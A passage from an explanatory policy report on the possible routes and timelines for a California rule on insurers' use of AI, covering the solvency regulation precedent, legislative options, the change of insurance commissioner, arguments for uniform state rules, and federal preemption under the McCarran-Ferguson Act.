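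The Office of Administrative Law has a faster process for emergencies, reviewing temporary regulations within ten days. The department would have to show that immediate action was necessary to avoid serious harm. That would be difficult so soon after it asked insurers whether any new safeguards were needed.

### The solvency regulation as a timetable

The solvency regulation took almost exactly a year from the first public draft to the final version. The right-hand column shows the dates for a rule on AI if the same intervals were counted from the December workshop.

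| Step | Solvency regulation | AI rule at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| Early public discussion | 14 November 2025 | 15 December 2026 |
| Revised text and announcement of hearing | 12 June 2026 | Mid-July 2027 |
| Public hearing | 28 July 2026 | Late August 2027 |
| Commissioner finalizes the regulation | 27 October 2026 | Late November 2027 |

The longest wait was the seven months between the early discussion and the revised text. The public then had 46 days before the hearing, one day more than the minimum comment period. California regulations usually take effect on the first day of a quarter, so a rule on this timetable would probably start in January 2028 or later.

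An AI rule could easily take longer than the solvency proposal. When the department discussed solvency, it already had four pages of draft text, and it was asking insurers for documents rather than telling them how to treat customers. Rules that can reduce insurers' business tend to attract more opposition, and some insurers resisted even the solvency proposal, as InsuranceNewsNet reported soon after the first discussion.

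### What insurers must report about AI under the solvency rule

The first draft of the regulation, the California Department of Insurance's *Workshop Text of Regulation Long-Term Solvency Planning* (2025), did not mention AI. It would have required insurers to consider "the growth in scale and complexity of large datasets and data processing", along with data quality and cyber security. In June, the department announced in *‘Resilience is a global responsibility’* (2026) that the regulation would address AI and that one of the aims was to protect consumers from its misuse.

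Under the draft, an insurer with more than $50 million in annual premiums nationwide would first assess which new risks could reasonably affect its underwriting, investments or operations. For each risk it judged material, meaning large enough to matter, it would then document its analysis and its plans for reducing the risk, with projections for 2030, 2040 and 2050. It would also have to state whether it had its own experts on technology risk and name any outside firms it used instead. Insurers of every size would keep data on technologies that reduce their policyholders' risks.

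The final version kept the $50 million threshold for the more demanding requirements, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026). Insurers must assess how AI and other challenges could affect their financial strength over the coming decades, then tell the department how they are analyzing and preparing for those risks. The department expects this to help it find weaknesses sooner.

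A home insurer that relies on a single vendor's model to decide which houses to cover might have to report a lot. If the model consistently underestimated fire damage, the company could charge too little to insure thousands of houses, and one bad fire season could threaten its ability to pay claims. But if the model wrongly rejected 300 customers with solar panels, the company could reasonably judge the financial effect immaterial and leave the rejections out of its report.

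The regulation also covers fewer insurers than its name suggests. The first draft applied to "domestic insurers", which in insurance law means companies organized in the state, and the department described the June version as covering "California-based" companies. Many large insurers that sell policies in California are organized elsewhere.

The solvency regulation is a useful precedent for the form of an AI rule. The department required insurers to keep an analysis and show it to the regulator, but did not limit what they may do with technology. It cited an existing statute on insurers' capital as its authority. A rule requiring insurers to keep an inventory of models and a record of tests could follow the same pattern if the department found a suitable statute on the treatment of customers.

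### Going through the legislature

The legislature can take steps the department cannot, such as requiring insurers to get underwriting models approved or letting the state regulate vendors directly. A commissioner can sponsor a bill and campaign for it but cannot vote on it. In early September 2026, the California Department of Insurance announced in *Commissioner Lara Advances Major Consumer Protection Package to Governor's Desk* (2026) that ten bills on subjects including insurers' accountability and privacy had reached the governor. Bills can still be vetoed at that stage, as the bill on publishing claims data was.

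Two recent bills suggest how long an AI bill might take. Legislators introduced SB 1120, on AI in medical decisions, in February 2024, and it took effect in January 2025. SB 354, the privacy bill, was much longer and affected every part of an insurer's business. Legislators introduced it in February 2025 and passed it in 2026, and its new duties will not apply to most insurers until July 2028.

An AI bill introduced early in 2027 and passed that autumn would normally take effect in January 2028, so a regulation would not necessarily be faster. A bill may also leave the details to the department, which would then have to start rulemaking.

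Changing Proposition 103 is harder. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in each house and must further the measure's purposes, and courts can strike it down if it doesn't. Under that test, legislators could probably require insurers to disclose more about their pricing models, but would find it much harder to exempt those models from public inspection.

### From Lara to Kim

Ricardo Lara leaves office on 4 January, five days after insurers' answers are due. He could issue a bulletin before then, based on the workshop and any answers that arrive early. Any action that takes longer will be up to his successor, Jane Kim.

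She can continue the inquiry, change its purpose or drop it. She could withdraw any bulletin that Lara issued. The solvency regulation would be harder to repeal, because she would need another rulemaking.

Kim does not appear to have commented publicly on insurers' use of AI. In an interview on 25 November, reported in *California Insurance Commissioner — Jane Kim Pushes 100-Day Reform Plan* (2026), she named three priorities for her first 100 days: improving claims payment and complaint procedures, widening eligibility for low-cost car insurance, and reorganizing the department. She also intends to seek legislation next year for her public disaster insurance program. These plans don't rule out work on AI, but the department may have fewer people to spare for it during the reorganization.

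Her criticism of the office she is taking over is more relevant. In Carrier Management's *Candidate Response* (2026), published in May, she argued that the department already had the power to require "transparency about underwriting decisions" and had hardly used it. She also wrote that California should not have a commissioner "who waits for the industry to come to the table voluntarily". Taken at face value, this suggests she would prefer compulsory questions to a voluntary survey and would try existing powers before seeking new ones. However, this was a campaign statement about the market in general, not a plan for regulating models.

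Kim has also criticized Lara's catastrophe model reforms because the commitments to cover more homes in return are voluntary. Insurers "can decline and leave", she said in Capitol Weekly's *Meet the insurance commissioner candidates*. She did not object there to the models themselves or to their secrecy. She defended the intervenor process, which lets outside parties challenge rates and which Lara's new rules affect, and said she wanted to make it more accessible to community groups. She also promised that the department would examine every rate filing closely, whether or not an intervenor took part.

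Insurers still hope to work with Kim, according to *Insurers hope to work with Kim on CA insurance ‘crisis’* (Carroll, 2026). They do not yet know whether she will treat the answers they send in December as a basis for discussion or as leads for her examiners.

### The case for uniform rules

Hilton (2023) reported in *NAIC survey* that insurers preferred uniform AI laws because complying with different requirements in different states is a burden. Hilton added that it might already be too late for the NAIC to create a uniform standard. State requirements have diverged further since then. Suppose a national insurer uses a single model to value car damage. Colorado can ask it for an inventory of the outside data and models it uses, Texas expects a person to approve consequential decisions, and the Connecticut proposal that Rodriguez reported calls for continual testing. Each demand is reasonable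 by itself, but the insurer would have to check every model update against three sets of expectations, and it might pass the cost on to customers.

A related argument is that insurers don't need new rules because existing ones apply. Regulators often say the same. The Texas bulletin requires lawful decisions "regardless of the tools and methods used". Rohit Chopra, who heads California's Business and Consumer Services Agency, told a conference in November that "there is no AI exception" to the state's licensing laws, according to Schroeder's *California Consumer Watchdog Chief Says AI Companies That Violate State Rules* (2026).

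This argument is right about what insurers owe their customers, but less convincing about how anyone would discover a violation. Existing law bars the 34 insurers in the roof example from discriminating unfairly, but they have never checked whether their model does. Requiring insurers to test their models would make the existing ban possible to enforce without changing what counts as discrimination.

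If California waited for a national rule that every state and the industry accepted, it might wait indefinitely. States can decline to adopt NAIC proposals, and insurers have opposed some proposals from both the NAIC and individual states. Chopra said that state regulators were looking for ways to work together on AI rules, which could reduce the differences between states without requiring them all to agree.

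California's rules cannot fully match those of other states, because Proposition 103 limits how insurers price car insurance in ways that most states do not. But the department could use the same definitions, forms and testing methods as other states while keeping its own limits on what insurers may do. This would address much of the objection about cost, because an insurer could test its model once and send the results to several regulators, even if they disagreed about whether a disparity was lawful.

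### Could the federal government block a California rule?

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to discourage states from regulating AI. *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that the order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that are more than "minimally burdensome", told the Commerce Department to list problematic ones, and threatened to withhold some federal grants. The White House said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. It has also urged Congress to override state AI laws that conflict with its approach. By mid-June 2026, there was no sign that the administration had sued a state or withheld money under the order, and states were introducing more AI bills than the year before.

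An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The task force would have to persuade a court that the law violated the Constitution or a federal statute. The McCarran-Ferguson Act gives state insurance rules unusual protection against both kinds of challenge.

A federal statute normally overrides any state law that conflicts with it, but McCarran-Ferguson protects state laws enacted to regulate "the business of insurance" unless the federal statute specifically relates to insurance. Suppose Congress passed a law that forbade states to require tests of AI models and did not mention insurance. California could probably still make home insurers test the roof model, because the rule would concern which homeowners get coverage. McCarran-Ferguson would not protect a state law requiring all employers to test their hiring software.

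The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 weakens the argument that differing state rules place an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce. In it, Congress declared that state regulation of insurance is in the public interest and that congressional silence should not be read as a barrier to it. The Supreme Court has treated this as permission for states to regulate insurance in ways that might otherwise interfere too much with interstate commerce. An insurer that must test its model differently in Connecticut and California can therefore reasonably complain about the cost, but it probably doesn't have a strong constitutional case.

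The protection covers only some of what insurers and their suppliers do. Courts ask whether a rule concerns matters such as spreading risk, the relationship between insurer and policyholder, or the reliability of the policy. Rules about pricing, refusals and claims easily meet this test. A rule requiring the roof model's vendor to register with the state is less certain to meet it, because the vendor does not insure anyone. The department could more easily defend a rule that bars insurers from using a vendor's model without the right to inspect it.

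Congress can also remove the protection that the McCarran-Ferguson Act gives state insurance law. It has already exempted self-insured employer health plans from that law. If Congress passed an AI statute that expressly included insurers, McCarran-Ferguson would not protect a conflicting California rule.
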